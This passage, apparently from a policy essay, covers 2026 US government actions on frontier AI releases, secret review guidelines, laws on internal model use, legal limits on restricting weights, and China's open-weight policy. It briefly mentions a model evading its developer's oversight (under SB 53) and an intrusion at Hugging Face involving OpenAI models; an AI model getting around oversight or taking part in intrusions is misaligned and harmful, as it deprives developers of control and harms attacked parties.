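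Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts supported it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't share. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). This is an argument about marginal risk, because switching off a hosted model protects nobody if people can do the same thing with one they have already downloaded.

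Politicians and customers objected to the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress called the action "a significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

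On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, saying that Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

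Nobody could use Fable 5 for about 19 days, and in return the public got a patch for a minor weakness and some promises about future models. Anthropic could probably have supplied both without a shutdown. The affair shows that a government can act as fast as any company, but this one did so by giving up expert advice and stated reasons, which are most of what public authority is supposed to add.

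#### GPT-5.6 Sol

After OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol, the government asked it to limit the release but did not order it to. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 customers instead of the public. The government approved each customer individually, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Officials had worried about hacking since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had "got everyone really worried", but conceded that there was some truth in the warning.

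OpenAI's own tests put Sol below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the delay in release as a "short-term step" but objected to making such delays the default, because they keep good tools from everyone, including defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that the public got the model on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

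This was a staged release in which the government chose the first users. OpenAI waited 13 days, and no law required it to. But Anthropic's models were offline at the time, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

#### The August guidelines

On 4 August the White House showed its framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, but it has not published the text. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to Fortune, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

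The US framework for reviewing frontier models excludes open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) said the exemption applies to models made by American companies. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. TechCentral.ie suggested the aim was to help the United States compete with China, whose companies release most of the leading open models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry they were considering whether to include open-weight models later.

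The exemption is hard to defend as a safety measure, because review before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights afterward. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for a better law, which would require developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks but wouldn't ban the models.

Critics also doubted that the framework was voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the country still had no predictable process set by statute. Anthropic wants one too, and its June statement supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases under a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The framework is secret, so it lacks that transparency and gives the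 public no more say than when companies decided alone.

### Models in use before anyone releases them

Both the August framework and the older publication norms apply when a developer is about to release something. That made sense for papers, because an unpublished paper affects hardly anyone. But a developer can use a model as soon as its training ends. Its staff may spend months using the model to write code, run experiments or search for software flaws, while outsiders have no access and no model card to read.

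The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company that developed it. One of the OpenAI models behind the intrusion had not been released, so OpenAI alone decided who could use it and with what safeguards. In September Axios reported that the White House framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models before release. The White House was not sharing the text of the framework, so some companies were relying on their memory of it.

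California's SB 53 goes furthest on internal use. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks.

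Developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are confidential. The law also mostly limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or catastrophic damage, so an intrusion in which a model only steals passwords might not count. But a state official now receives some written information about models that the public has never heard of.

European law covers internal use less directly. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. Signatories of the code of practice also have to protect unreleased weights from theft. Most other duties begin when the developer puts the model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.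 A company that uses a model only to speed up its own research could plausibly claim this exclusion.

Anthropic's promises to the US government in June have a similar gap. The company offered officials expanded early access to models and safeguards before "broad release", which may come long after its own staff start using a model. A better trigger for access would be the first substantial use of a model inside the company. This date would be harder for regulators to observe than a public launch, so they would have to rely on records, inspections and employees who speak up. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

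### Can a government stop someone from publishing weights?

A government that wanted to close these gaps for open models would face two legal obstacles in the United States. One is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights for ideas, and on these grounds Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argued that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they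 are built from expression and reproduce it. If so, courts would have to apply their strictest test to any law restricting them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepted that some laws on weights could violate the First Amendment, but not that safety laws generally do.

I think Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights as a tool, but scientists do publish weights so that others can check a claim, and a judge might give that some protection. The method of control also matters. Mark and Scher concluded in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they treated limits on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle recommended in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any licensing system include free-speech protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

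The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. A licensing system for weights could follow the same pattern, with a fixed deadline for the government and a judge who could see classified test results. The letter to Anthropic met none of these conditions. It concerned access to a hosted model, where the free speech claim is different, but the same procedure would be even harder to defend if used against a university that wanted to publish its weights.

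#### Export controls

The other obstacle is that export law fits models badly. A weights file can be sent abroad, but in June the government applied the law to people who only sent questions to a model and read the answers. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.

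Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, since they can copy its abilities by distillation. But people can also, with a lot of effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, and the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, before a court had ruled on any of this.

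The law on weights is clearer but less useful. The export rules generally don't apply to software already widely available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. Even a broader rule would have no practical effect on a model after publication, because foreign users who already had a copy would not need to import one.

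In 1979, at the US government's request, a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, one of the very few times an American court has allowed a prior restraint. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A court order against an American AI developer would lose its purpose just as quickly if a foreign company released an equivalent model.

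Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The obvious time is before a model is first uploaded, but governments can also restrict the sale of advanced processors, which slows the training of new models and makes the largest ones harder to run. Just Security published the more sceptical view that export controls would require developers of open models to check who their users were, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

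### Will China restrict open weights?

American law can't stop a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou, so China may make the most important decisions about open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Because the government has let them continue, he concludes that officials did not consider models such as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

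In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness". Webster disagrees with some observers who took this as a firm commitment to open weights, because Xi went on to call for security and controllability and ended by urging better protection against loss of control. Chinese rules on generative AI also treat development and security as equally important. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two.

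Openness has served China well so far. It has put Chinese models into products around the world, won customers for Chinese cloud companies, and helped start-ups attract investors and staff. It also lets others run the models on their own processors, which helps companies that can't buy enough advanced chips to serve every user themselves.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the Chinese government's mind. The government already has extensive control of the internet inside China, and a dissident who ran a powerful model at home would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and watch what users post. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to persuade the government. For example, someone in another country could download a Chinese model and use it to attack Chinese companies.

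An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that regulating AI at home would only give China the lead, as many Americans argue. If the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear open weights, it and the US government might agree on limits that neither would accept alone. They would need to agree on what to test and who would see the results, and China would be giving up an advantage that the United States does not have.

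When Webster wrote in August, Chinese officials could still find it reassuring that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking in British and American tests. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is no longer far behind, and anyone can download it.
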